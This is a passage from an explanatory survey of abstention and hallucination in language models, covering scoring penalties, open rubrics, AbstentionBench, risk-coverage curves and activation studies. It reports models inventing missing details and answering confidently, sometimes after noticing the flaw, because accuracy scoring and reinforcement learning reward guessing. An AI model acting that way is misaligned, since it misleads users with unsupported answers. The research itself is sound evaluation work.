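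| Instruction to check first | 52.7% | 0.4% | 89.1% |
| Training to check first | 88.5% | 7.6% | 86.8% |

Gu and colleagues describe the downside of training as mild, but their figure for correctness appears to cover only the questions that the model answered. One intermediate version of the Qwen3 model answered 76.8% of the questions but has a correctness of 89.0%, which would be impossible if the figure covered all of them. As a share of all answerable questions, the DeepSeek model's correct answers fell from about 92% without instructions to about 80% after training.

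Compared with the instruction alone, training raised the abstention rate by 35.8 percentage points on unanswerable questions and by 7.2 points on answerable ones. If a justified abstention does as much good as a needless one does harm, training helps overall only when more than about 17% of questions are unanswerable. Gu and colleagues argue that an unsupported answer can do more harm than a needless abstention in fields such as medicine, which would lower that threshold.

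Over-abstention does not always withhold a correct answer. Yu and colleagues' 122 questions were all answerable from dates the model had learned, so every abstention counted as over-abstention. But nearly three quarters of the answers the model did give were wrong, and many users would have preferred "insufficient evidence". Reporting accuracy on attempted questions alongside over-abstention helps readers judge whether a model is abstaining needlessly or on questions it would probably get wrong.

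## Scoring rules for correct answers, errors and abstentions

After a grader sorts a model's replies into correct answers, errors and abstentions, the evaluator decides how many points each type is worth. This choice determines whether an unsure model scores higher by guessing or by abstaining. It can also reverse the ranking of two models even when their grades stay the same.

### Why accuracy rewards guessing

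Accuracy gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for an error or an abstention. If a model's best answer has probability *p* of being right, answering has an expected score of *p* and abstaining scores zero, so answering gives the higher expected score whenever *p* is above zero. OpenAI gives the example of a model that has no information about someone's birthday. Guessing "September 10" has a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" earns nothing.

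An evaluator can change this incentive by subtracting *L* points for each error. The expected score for answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *L*

Abstaining still scores zero, so answering pays only when this expression is positive, which means

*p* > *t*, where *t* = *L* / (1 + *L*)

| Penalty for an error (*L*) | Chance of being right above which answering pays (*t*) |
|---|---|
| 0 (accuracy) | 0% |
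| 1 (net score) | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

Even a tiny penalty deters a blind guess. For the birthday, anything above 1/364 of a point makes abstaining the better choice.

The same reasoning applies to questions that have no ordinary answer. For the question about Curie and uranium, *p* is zero whatever year the model gives. But a model that misses the false premise may estimate that its year has some chance of being right, and under accuracy scoring it loses nothing by answering. A penalty for errors lowers the score for an invented year, but abstaining still earns zero, so the model gets no credit for detecting the false premise. Such questions therefore need a separate rule, like SQuAD 2.0's full credit for abstaining.

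### Penalties in exams and earlier tests

Exam boards penalized wrong answers long before anyone tested language models. Until 2016, the SAT, an American college admission test, deducted a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a question with five options. With *L* = 0.25, the threshold is 20%, which is also the chance that a blind guess is right. A student who could rule out one option had a 25% chance and should have guessed. The American Mathematics Competitions reward blanks instead, giving 6 points for a correct answer, 1.5 for a blank and none for an error. This sets the threshold at 25%, so a blind guess among five options scores less on average than a blank.

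Exam boards chose these values to cancel out the gain from lucky guesses, so they give little guidance for language models. A question such as "When was Kalai born?" has hundreds of possible answers, so a penalty that only cancelled out that gain would be close to zero. A larger penalty needs a different justification, such as the harm a false answer does.

Engineers have studied the trade-off between errors and abstentions since at least 1970, when C. K. Chow analysed pattern-recognition systems that could decline to classify an unclear input. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) cites Chow for the rule that such a system should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds a threshold set by the penalties for errors and abstentions.

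CRAG, a 2024 test by researchers at Meta and their collaborators, penalizes incorrect answers from systems that answer questions using retrieved documents. It gives 1 point for a perfect answer, 0.5 for an acceptable one with minor flaws, 0 for a missing answer and −1 for an incorrect one. Apart from the half credit, this is the net score (correct answers minus incorrect ones), so answering raises a system's expected score only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be correct. One of CRAG's eight question types has a false premise.

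### How a small penalty reverses a ranking

OpenAI's published SimpleQA results for two of its models show how much the penalty matters. The first three rows of the table are OpenAI's figures, and the other rows are derived from them.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Score with *L* = 0 | 22 | 24 |
| Score with *L* = 1 | −4 | −51 |
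| Score with *L* = 3 | −56 | −201 |
| Score with *L* = 9 | −212 | −651 |

o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. If a correct answer earns one point and an error loses *L* points, the two models' scores are equal when 22 − 26*L* = 24 − 75*L*, or *L* ≈ 0.04. o4-mini therefore ranks first only if the penalty for an error is less than about 4% of the credit for a correct answer. That penalty is probably too small for almost any use of factual answers.

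A program that always abstained would score higher than both models at *L* = 1. But SimpleQA leaves out easy questions by design, and the same models would have positive net scores on an easier set. Whether a net score is positive or negative therefore depends on the questions as well as the model.

The last two rows also apply a penalty that the models were not told about. The standard SimpleQA prompt doesn't mention one, so the models had no reason to abstain whenever they were less than 90% sure.

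### How common accuracy scoring is

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, April 2026) that accuracy scoring helps explain why models still invent facts. Developers choose training data, methods and finished models partly by benchmark scores. If those scores reward guessing, development favours models that guess. Three of the paper's four authors work or worked at OpenAI.

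Under simplifying assumptions, Kalai and colleagues prove that a model trained only to predict text will have an error rate at least roughly equal to the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training can teach the model to abstain on such facts, but scoring by accuracy gives developers no reason to value abstention.

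"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten evaluations to see how commonly scoring gives no credit for abstaining. They came from four leaderboards, two of which were accessed in June 2025, and covered science, mathematics, reasoning, programming, instruction-following and general chat. Nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, which rates replies to real user requests from 1 to 10. Its instructions may still favour guessing, because a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6.

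One of the ten, Humanity's Last Exam, also reports calibration error, which measures how far a model's stated confidence differs from its actual success rate. Kalai and colleagues explain that this can't replace a penalty, because a model that always answers wrongly and always states 0% confidence has no calibration error.

Ten evaluations are a small sample, and two of the leaderboards were collections that shared three tests. The survey also left out evaluations that reward abstention. For example, one of the leaderboards belongs to HELM, whose safety section includes BBQ, a test where "I don't know" is often the correct answer. Still, the sample includes several tests that AI companies routinely cite in their announcements, and those tests are the most likely to influence development.

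The survey shows that an incentive exists, but it doesn't measure how strongly developers respond to it. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini after o4-mini even though, by its own figures, the newer model was less accurate on SimpleQA. This is weak evidence against a strong effect.

### Stating the rule in the prompt

Kalai and colleagues propose that evaluators tell the model how they will score errors and abstentions. They call this an open rubric, and a test that omits this has a closed rubric. For the net score, evaluators could tell the model that correct answers receive 1 and incorrect answers −1, so it should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be correct. For accuracy, they could tell it that only correct answers earn credit, so it should make its best guess.

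One proposal is to add open rubrics, which state the penalty for errors, to existing benchmarks. Its proponents prefer this to a separate hallucination test, which would have little influence if most leaderboards still rewarded guessing. They also argue that open rubrics are fairer. Under a closed rubric, a developer has to choose how cautious a model should be without knowing the penalty, and no imperfect model can do best at every penalty. Under an open rubric, the same model can guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high.

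An evaluator can express the same threshold in several ways. The table shows three scales for a threshold of 75%.

| Scale | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for errors | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| Reward for abstaining | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Both rescaled | 0.25 | 0 | −0.75 |

All three scales produce the same ranking, because each score is a stretched or shifted version of the others. Kalai and colleagues use the reward, which they find easier to understand. Their 2025 preprint misprints the penalty for this threshold as 2. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses the third scale, on which the expected score for answering is *p* − *t*.

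A scoring rule may be harder to follow when the prompt states only the penalty for a wrong answer than when it states the confidence threshold for answering, because the model has to derive the threshold itself. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) and *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) both use prompts that state only the penalty. *Honesty over Accuracy* tested 11 models on mathematics, medicine and science questions. In one of its conditions, a wrong answer loses 100 points, so a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure, but the prompt doesn't state that figure.

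### An experiment with four models

Kalai and colleagues tested whether different scoring rules would encourage developers to adopt a technique that reduces errors. They used all 4,326 SimpleQA questions and a simple consistency check:

1. The model answers the question twice, independently.
2. The same model judges whether the two answers agree.
3. If they agree, the system gives the first answer. Otherwise, it abstains.

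They ran the test with the ordinary prompt and then with open rubrics for *L* = 0, 1, 3 and 9. The table gives scores for the first two penalties, with arrows pointing from the score before the check to the score after it. All the differences are statistically significant.

| Model | Closed rubric, *L* = 0 | Closed rubric, *L* = 1 | Open rubric, *L* = 0 | Open rubric, *L* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
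| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The score at *L* = 1 is the share correct minus the share wrong, so the error rates can be calculated from the first two columns of scores. With the ordinary prompt, the check cut errors from 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro, from 44% to 14% for GPT-5, from 47% to 15% for Grok 4 and from 30% to 20% for Claude Opus 4.5. It also lowered the share of correct answers by 3 to 13 percentage points. Accuracy reflects only that loss, so a developer who relied on it would reject the check for all four models. With a penalty per error above about 0.2 to 0.5, depending on the model, the check would raise the score.

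Stating the rule helped even without the check. At *L* = 1, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. Kalai and colleagues found that, in all cases but one, the models abstained more often as the stated threshold rose.

The models still didn't abstain often enough. Without the check, all four had negative scores at *L* = 3 and *L* = 9, so each would have scored higher by never answering. A negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right at *L* = 3, or fewer than 90% at *L* = 9. Kalai and colleagues interpret these scores as a sign of strong overconfidence.

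The improvement at *L* = 0 is weaker evidence for open rubrics. Abstaining is pointless when errors carry no penalty, so for that condition Kalai and colleagues changed the last step and had the model pick the better of its two answers. The gains of one or two points therefore come from a different technique, which might also improve scores under ordinary accuracy scoring. At *L* = 1, the original check improved the score whether or not the prompt stated the rule, so the incentive came from the penalty itself. The check also requires three calls to the model instead of one, and none of the scores account for the extra calls.

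### Choosing a penalty

Setting a penalty means judging how much harm an error does compared with how much good a correct answer does, and no single value suits every question. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that inventing the meaning of an acronym usually does less harm than inventing the capacity of an elevator, and that overstating the capacity is worse than a small mistake that helps a student study. They consider the net score's 50% threshold inappropriate for some uses, though arguably better than accuracy's threshold of zero.

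Leaving out penalties for errors is still a judgment about how bad errors are, since accuracy scores a false answer the same as an admission of ignorance. Evaluators can make the choice of penalty less arbitrary by stating several confidence thresholds for answering and reporting a score for each. The thresholds then don't have to match the harm that errors cause in any particular application, as long as the same ones are included in every model's prompt.

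A more serious problem with open rubrics, which state the scoring rule in the prompt, is that people rarely mention a threshold when they ask a question. Kalai and colleagues concede that closed rubrics better reflect ordinary use. A model could learn to be careful only when a prompt mentions scoring, so it would do well on open rubrics but still invent answers for its users. Evaluators can check for this by also asking the questions with an ordinary prompt and penalizing wrong answers when they score the responses.

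### Following the rule as a separate skill

The calculation behind a penalty assumes that a model can estimate its chance of being right and will compare that estimate with the threshold. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* points out that the scoring rule provides an incentive but doesn't ensure that the model knows its chance of being right. A model may also have a good estimate but ignore the threshold.

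Moon, an independent researcher, tried to separate these abilities in 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Moon asked them 500 short factual questions, using the rule from Kalai and colleagues at several thresholds. Some prompts also contained the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

At a threshold of 75%, this extra line raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% had almost no effect, lowering the abstention rate by only 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, the same change lowered it by 5.5 points, although a higher threshold should make models abstain more. Some models also declined a question at one threshold and answered it at a higher one. One model did this on 40% of the questions.

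In another test, Moon removed the need for a model to judge its own answers. The prompt showed the model its earlier answer, stated the probability that the answer was correct, gave the rule and asked whether to answer or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.46 on a smaller set of questions. But when Qwen3-14B had to judge its own answers, with the extra line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased its abstention rate by only 3.4 points.

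These results don't directly apply to the strongest models, since the four in the *Nature* experiment did respond to the threshold. Some of the flat rates may also reflect correct use of the rule, because a model that gives nearly every answer less than a 50% chance of being right should abstain at all three thresholds. Moon notes that most decisions made with the extra line fit this pattern. It doesn't explain the results for prompts without the line, where a stricter rule led to more answers.

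A low score on an open rubric can therefore mean that a model misjudges its chances of being correct or that it doesn't apply the rule. To distinguish the two, Moon recommends reporting how often a model abstains, whether its decisions respond to the threshold and which questions it answers. Whether a model can follow the rule is worth testing in its own right, because a user who says "answer only if you're sure" is also setting a threshold.

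### When accuracy is the right measure

Accuracy is a reasonable metric when an evaluator wants to measure a model's knowledge or abilities. For example, a researcher comparing two training methods may care only about which one helps a model store more facts. Accuracy can also be reasonable when errors do little harm. If a program tests all the code a model writes and discards the failures, a wrong attempt wastes only time.

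If one model guesses and another abstains, comparing their accuracy doesn't compare their knowledge. Kalai and colleagues reran the SimpleQA comparison using GPT-5-mini and o4-mini. With the ordinary prompt, o4-mini was more accurate, at 20.6% against 16.0%. When the prompt told both models to guess, GPT-5-mini was more accurate, at 21.8% against 20.2%, though its errors rose sharply. The same instruction raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 37% to 46%. With the ordinary prompt, it had abstained on about a third of the questions, so its accuracy understated how many it could answer correctly.

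An evaluator who wants to measure knowledge should therefore tell every model to make its best guess. The resulting accuracy is a fair measure of recall, but it doesn't show whether a model would abstain when it should.

### AA-Omniscience's two measures

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an update of the test of expert knowledge by Jackson and colleagues described earlier. The company reports accuracy, the net score (from −100 to 100) and the hallucination rate, which is still the share of wrong answers among replies that are not fully correct. The leading models differ between the three measures.

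| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net score | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 | Claude Opus 5.5, 48 | Claude Fable 5.1, 46 |
| Accuracy | Claude Fable 5.1 (max), 68% | Claude Fable 5.1 (xhigh), 67% | Claude Opus 5.5 (xhigh), 66% |
| Hallucination rate (lowest) | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 11% | Command A+, 14% |

(The labels "max" and "xhigh" are settings for how much effort a model spends. The two Claude models in the first row used "max".)

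The two models appear to use different strategies. Claude Fable 5.1 at its maximum setting answered 68% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 46, so about 22% of its replies were wrong. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the 32% of questions it didn't get right, was therefore about 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score and hallucination rate imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong, and gave partial answers or abstained on the rest. Gemini 4 Carbon leads on the net score, which subtracts one point for each wrong answer, but Claude Fable 5.1 would lead if the penalty were below about 0.5 points.

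A low hallucination rate doesn't require much knowledge. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%, but it isn't in the top three on net score. Together, these imply that it answered fewer than half the questions correctly. The table gives a more extreme, hypothetical case with 100 questions.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
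| Knows little | 5 | 5 | 90 | 5% | 50% |
| Knows a lot | 80 | 10 | 10 | 50% | 89% |

The first model has a much lower hallucination rate, but half of its answers are false. The second gives twice as many wrong answers in total, but its answers are far more reliable. A program that always abstained would have a hallucination rate of 0%, and a model that always gave a full answer would have a rate of 100% even if it got 99 of the 100 questions right.

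The comparison is misleading because each rate's denominator contains only the questions that the model failed to answer correctly. There are 95 of these for the first model and 20 for the second, and the 20 are probably the hardest, so the two rates describe performance on different sets of questions. The measure is still useful for showing how often a model says something false when it doesn't produce the right answer. Readers should see it alongside accuracy or the share of all replies that are wrong.

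Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy for current models, so most models score lower on the new version than on the old. It also compared 86 models' scores on the public and private questions. The average difference was only 0.2 points, which suggests that models have gained little from seeing the public questions during training.

AA-Omniscience's questions all have answers, so the test measures whether a model can detect gaps in its knowledge. A model that can do this may still miss a false premise. For example, extensive knowledge of Marie Curie may lead a model to answer the uranium question confidently.

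### Risk-coverage curves

A risk-coverage curve shows a model's error rate at every level of caution, so evaluators don't have to choose a single penalty for wrong answers. Coverage is the share of questions the model answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. To draw the curve, an evaluator collects an answer and a confidence value for every question, ranks the answers by confidence, and calculates the risk for the most confident 10%, the most confident 20%, and so on.

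Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 55 right. Among its 20 most confident answers, one is wrong, an error rate, or risk, of 5%. Among the top 50, ten are wrong, a risk of 20%. At full coverage, the risk is 45%. A hospital that could tolerate a risk of 5% would use only the 20 most confident answers, while a quiz player would use all 100.

The right-hand end of the curve shows the error rate when the model has to answer every question, and the slope shows how well the model's confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, the curve would be flat, and abstaining would reduce the number of answers without making the remaining ones more reliable.

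Moon's results provide a few points on such a curve. Moon had the models answer every question and then judge whether each answer was correct. Moon converted those judgments into probabilities and used a separate program to withhold answers whose probability was below the threshold. The table compares this method with giving the models the rule and the "I abstain" line. The figures are averages over the same 12 model versions.

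| Threshold | Coverage, outside program | Risk, outside program | Coverage, model decides | Risk, model decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46% | 29% | 7% | 18% |
| 75% | 17% | 18% | 9% | 16% |
| 90% | 4% | 11% | 8% | 19% |

With the outside program, coverage and risk both fell as the threshold rose. When the models made the decision themselves, both measures stayed almost constant, so the stated threshold gave users little control over how many errors they would see.

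A single test result is one point on a model's risk-coverage curve. In OpenAI's comparison, gpt-5-thinking-mini had 48% coverage and 54% risk, while o4-mini had 99% coverage and 76% risk. This doesn't prove that gpt-5-thinking-mini was better at recognising its own errors, because o4-mini's risk might also have fallen if it had abstained on its least certain answers. However, o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly, and to match gpt-5-thinking-mini at 48% coverage it would have had to keep correct answers to at least 22% of the questions, which would require it to be very good at recognising its own errors.

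The curve depends on confidence values that remain meaningful on new questions. Moon's program used questions with known answers to convert the models' judgments into probabilities, and its success depended on the choice of questions. When Moon set it up on TriviaQA's quiz questions and applied it to PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure subjects, it answered 29% of PopQA's questions at the 75% threshold and made so many errors that always abstaining would have scored higher.

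## What models do when a question cannot be answered

Rewarding abstention helps only if a model can tell when to abstain. A model that answers an unanswerable question may have missed the problem, or it may have noticed the problem and answered anyway, as with the faulty recommendation requests described earlier. Better detection would help only if the model had missed the problem.

### AbstentionBench

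AbstentionBench is the broadest test of whether models abstain when they should. Kirichenko and colleagues shortlisted 82 existing datasets, kept those where abstaining is the right response to at least some questions, and added a few of their own. The resulting benchmark has 20 datasets, with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions as well as answerable ones. The questions fall into six types.

| Type | Example of how a dataset supplies such questions |
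|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Asking about future events or unsolved problems |
| False premise | Asking why something untrue is the case |
| Stale | Asking about facts that changed after the models' training |
| Subjective | Asking for a verdict that depends on personal views |
| Underspecified context | Removing all details about the patient from a medical question |
| Underspecified intent | Omitting which country a question is about |

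For three of the datasets, Kirichenko and colleagues deleted everything before the final question in mathematics and science problems. Doing this to the boots problem described earlier would leave only the question of what the boots cost. A model that still gave a price would have to make up the missing information.

The main comparison covers GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Qwen 2.5 32B, Mistral 7B, OLMo 7B and four versions of Llama with 8 to 405 billion parameters. The other ten are two reasoning models, which write out long working before answering, and versions of Llama from different stages of training.

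A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judges whether each reply is an abstention. Abstentions include replies that express uncertainty or answer only part of the question. The judge's verdicts matched human labels on about 88% of a sample, so small differences between models mean little. The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. Kirichenko and colleagues also report precision, the share of a model's abstentions that were appropriate, which was generally high.

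Recall ranged from nearly perfect on a set of questions about unknown facts to nearly zero on the medical questions without patient details. GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 32B had the best averages, but no model was best on every dataset. Increasing the size of the Llama models from 8 to 405 billion parameters barely changed their average recall. Greater accuracy didn't reliably improve recall either. Models that solved more of the school mathematics problems also abstained more on the versions with deleted context, but the more accurate models abstained less on questions about recent changes.

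A system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's question) describing when to abstain raised recall with little loss of precision. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that the prompt fixes an underlying inability to reason about uncertainty. But the improvement suggests that some failures came from a default assumption that the user wants an answer, which an instruction can override.

### The effect of reasoning training

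To isolate the effect of reasoning training, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from: DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average. They also abstained less on mathematics and science questions, the subjects their training emphasised. On those subjects, s1.1 answered more of the answerable questions correctly than Qwen 2.5 did, but it abstained much less on the unanswerable ones.

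The 24% figure is an average over only two pairs of models, but other results are consistent with it. Tülu 3's developers released a version after each stage of training, and abstention fell after the stage that used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer and rewards correct ones. Raising s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens increased its accuracy but did not improve abstention, which became worse on one dataset. The test cut off reasoning at the limit and made the model write its final answer. This could have discouraged abstention, but in that case a longer limit should have helped. Results for o1 at different levels of reasoning effort were mixed.

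*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, September 2026) tested six pairs of newer open models, each with an ordinary and a reasoning model. The models had 4 to 32 billion parameters and included Qwen3 and Olmo 3.1. The prompt warned that information might be missing and told the models to abstain if so. The ordinary models were better at abstaining than at answering, while the reasoning models were the reverse. This gap between the two skills is less direct evidence than the drop in AbstentionBench, because it also widens if reasoning training improves answers without changing abstention.

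AbstentionBench's models date from 2024 and early 2025, so its figures don't describe current systems. More recent tests are too narrow to give a comparable overall rate, but they show that strong models of 2026 still often failed to abstain. In May 2026, Gu and colleagues reported that several open and closed models abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of underspecified questions, despite doing well on solvable ones. The models that attempted the altered linguistics puzzles described earlier, including GPT-5.4, also rarely abstained.

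### Evidence from written reasoning

The simplest way to check whether a reasoning model detected a problem with a question is to read its working. Gu and colleagues used a language model to judge whether the working identified missing or ambiguous information and, separately, whether the reasoning model abstained in its final answer. They call the difference the detection-to-abstention gap.

The two rates divide the replies into three groups, which the table shows for a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1 and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. This grouping relies on the assumption that a model recognized the problem whenever it abstained, which was true of all 200 abstentions that human annotators checked.

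| Model and condition | Problem not mentioned in working | Mentioned, but answered | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, no instruction | 54.7% | 26.7% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek, told to check first | 43.5% | 3.8% | 52.7% |
| DeepSeek, trained to check first | 11.3% | 0.2% | 88.5% |
| Qwen3, no instruction | 47.1% | 31.8% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3, told to check first | 27.2% | 7.0% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3, trained to check first | 27.1% | 0.5% | 72.4% |

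Both explanations are therefore partly right. Without instructions, the problem with the question appeared in the working in about a third of the DeepSeek model's failures and two fifths of Qwen3's, and there was no sign of it in the rest.

With the instruction, the models almost never recognized the problem and then answered anyway. The instruction raised DeepSeek's detection rate by only 11 percentage points but its abstention rate by 34. DeepSeek could evidently act on what it had noticed once the prompt made clear that abstaining was acceptable, so some of the failures without the instruction may reflect a reasonable guess that an answer was expected. After training, DeepSeek's detection rate was much higher than with the instruction, but Qwen3's was the same, so nearly all of Qwen3's remaining failures were on questions where its working never mentioned the problem.

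Models often mention the missing information early. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that models identified what was missing within about the first quarter of their reasoning. Some models then estimated the missing number and used it in their calculation. For example, a model might write that a campus commonly has a certain number of students and calculate with that number.

Written reasoning is an imperfect record of what a model has detected, because the model may leave out a problem it detected or express doubt out of habit. When Kirichenko and colleagues gave their judge the reasoning as well as the answer, the judge found more expressions of uncertainty, but its precision fell, especially for s1.1. That model's training encourages it to write "Wait" and criticise its own work, so it also expresses doubt about questions it can answer.

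### Interrupting the model to ask

Evaluators can also stop a model partway through its reasoning and ask for its answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues did this with five open reasoning models and 1,000 unanswerable mathematics problems in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (AAAI 2026). They prompted the models to use only the information provided, add no assumptions, and reply "I don't know" with a reason if the problem was unsolvable.

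The models failed in two ways. Sometimes they invented a missing detail and gave an answer, as when one model added a $9.99 handling charge that was not in the problem. Other times they reached no conclusion within 10,000 tokens, often because they kept returning to the same missing detail. The last column of the table combines two of Liu and colleagues' results to show how often a model invented an answer even though it had abstained at least once when interrupted.

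| Model | Abstained | No conclusion | Invented an answer | Invented, but abstained when interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 17.9% | 52.9% | 29.3% | 10.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 22.4% | 54.1% | 23.5% | 4.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 35.0% | 38.0% | 27.0% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.2% | 36.3% | 18.6% | 8.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 52.5% | 30.6% | 17.0% | 6.8% |

Every model failed to finish more often than it invented an answer. Counting every failure to abstain as a hallucination would therefore more than double the rate at which these models appear to invent answers.

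A single "I don't know" is weak evidence that a model has recognized a problem as unanswerable, because the model is interrupted many times per problem and can say it each time. When R1-Distill-Llama-8B eventually invented an answer, it had abstained at an average of only 7.8% of the interruptions. But these replies were probably not random. In another experiment, a program responded to the first "I don't know" by warning the model about missing information and ending its reasoning. Accuracy on answerable problems fell by less than four percentage points in the three models tested, which suggests that the models seldom gave this reply when they would otherwise have answered correctly.

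Liu and colleagues also asked the models at each stopping point to explain why the problem was unanswerable. The models gave a correct explanation for 81% to 98% of the problems on which they later invented an answer. This shows that the models can find the flaw when told that there is one, which is easier than noticing it unprompted. It is not strong evidence that they had already noticed the flaw, because a model that had not could start looking for it after reading the request.

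Liu and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to distinguish answerable from unanswerable problems using the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. The classifier's accuracy rose as the reasoning progressed and exceeded 80% by the end for most models. The activations therefore contain information about answerability, but this result doesn't show that the information affects whether the models answer.

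### Reading activations before the answer

Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, looked for signs that a model recognizes an unanswerable prompt before it writes anything. They used mathematics and programming prompts that are impossible to answer under a formal rule, paired with similar answerable ones. When asked for the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined, a model replied "0".

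They measured recognition in three steps:

1. They recorded a model's activations for prompts of both kinds and removed the main patterns that answerable prompts share, such as topic and format.
2. They subtracted the average activation for answerable prompts from the average for impossible ones. The result is a direction in the space of activations.
3. They scored new prompts by how closely their activations aligned with that direction.

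Across 11 models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, a randomly chosen impossible prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen answerable one about 94% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Six models without instruction training did at least as well on the mathematics prompts, at about 98%, so the signal doesn't depend on that training.

Du and Hu then compared this direction with the one associated with refusing harmful requests. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular, the average similarity was 0.087. A low value is expected, since a question about an undefined cotangent has little in common with a dangerous request. They also made a more relevant comparison, with the direction that separates replies acknowledging the impossibility from replies that answered anyway. That similarity was 0.40, so the direction for impossibility only partly matches the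 one for acknowledging it. Du and Hu conclude that the models represent the problem but don't reliably connect it to abstention.

An intervention supports a causal role for the direction. Adding it to a model's activations during generation made the model more likely to treat answerable prompts as invalid, and subtracting it made the model less likely to treat impossible prompts as invalid. In Mistral 7B, the share of replies affected was 33 to 44 percentage points higher than with a random direction. Results for three other models were less consistent, and both interventions failed for Qwen3-14B on mathematics.

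These findings don't clearly extend to questions with missing facts. On SQuAD 2.0 questions whose answers weren't in the passage, adding the direction had a weaker effect, and models abstained too rarely for Du and Hu to measure the effect of subtracting it. The 94% figure covers all the impossible prompts together, so it doesn't show that the signal was present whenever a model answered one. Even a clear signal shows only that an outside program given labelled examples can extract the information.

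### What training results suggest about the cause

If models often recognise a problem with a question and still answer it, training may have taught them to. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) uses the term "hallucination tax", which it credits to Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), for cases where models invent missing conditions and answer confidently after reinforcement learning. A likely reason is that the training problems all have answers, so abstaining never earns a reward. Accuracy scoring creates the same incentive to guess, but here the incentive acts directly on the model during training.

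An experiment by Liang and colleagues supports this explanation. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions to create Abstain-R1, which abstained on 68.1% of unanswerable test questions. When they left unanswerable questions out of the training, the model abstained on only 4.4%, down from 9.4% before any of this training. However, this version answered 67.5% of the answerable questions correctly, compared with 57.2% for Abstain-R1.

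Abstain-R1's training also rewards the model for naming what is missing. For an unanswerable question, the model receives 0.3 points for saying "I don't know" and another 0.7 if its explanation matches a reference. It loses a point for abstaining on an answerable question. One problem defines *x* and asks for *x*² + *y*, so the explanation must say that *y* is undefined to receive the additional 0.7 points. If the model abstains but says the problem is with *x*, it receives only 0.3.

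The table shows why this check is useful. It gives results for unanswerable questions in Liang and colleagues' own test.

| Model | Abstained | Abstained and named the right problem |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47.2% | 2.3% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 56.9% | 30.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52.2% | 46.5% |
| Abstain-R1 | 68.1% | 55.1% |

The first two models abstained fairly often but almost never gave the right reason. Adding five worked examples to the prompt raised Qwen2.5 7B's rate of correct explanations from 2.3% to 36.7% but barely changed its abstention rate. The model could often identify the problem once it had seen what kind of explanation to give, so the low rates without examples don't necessarily mean that the models abstained on questions that merely looked difficult. The check may also favour Abstain-R1, because DeepSeek-V3 generated both Abstain-R1's training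 examples and the test's reference explanations.

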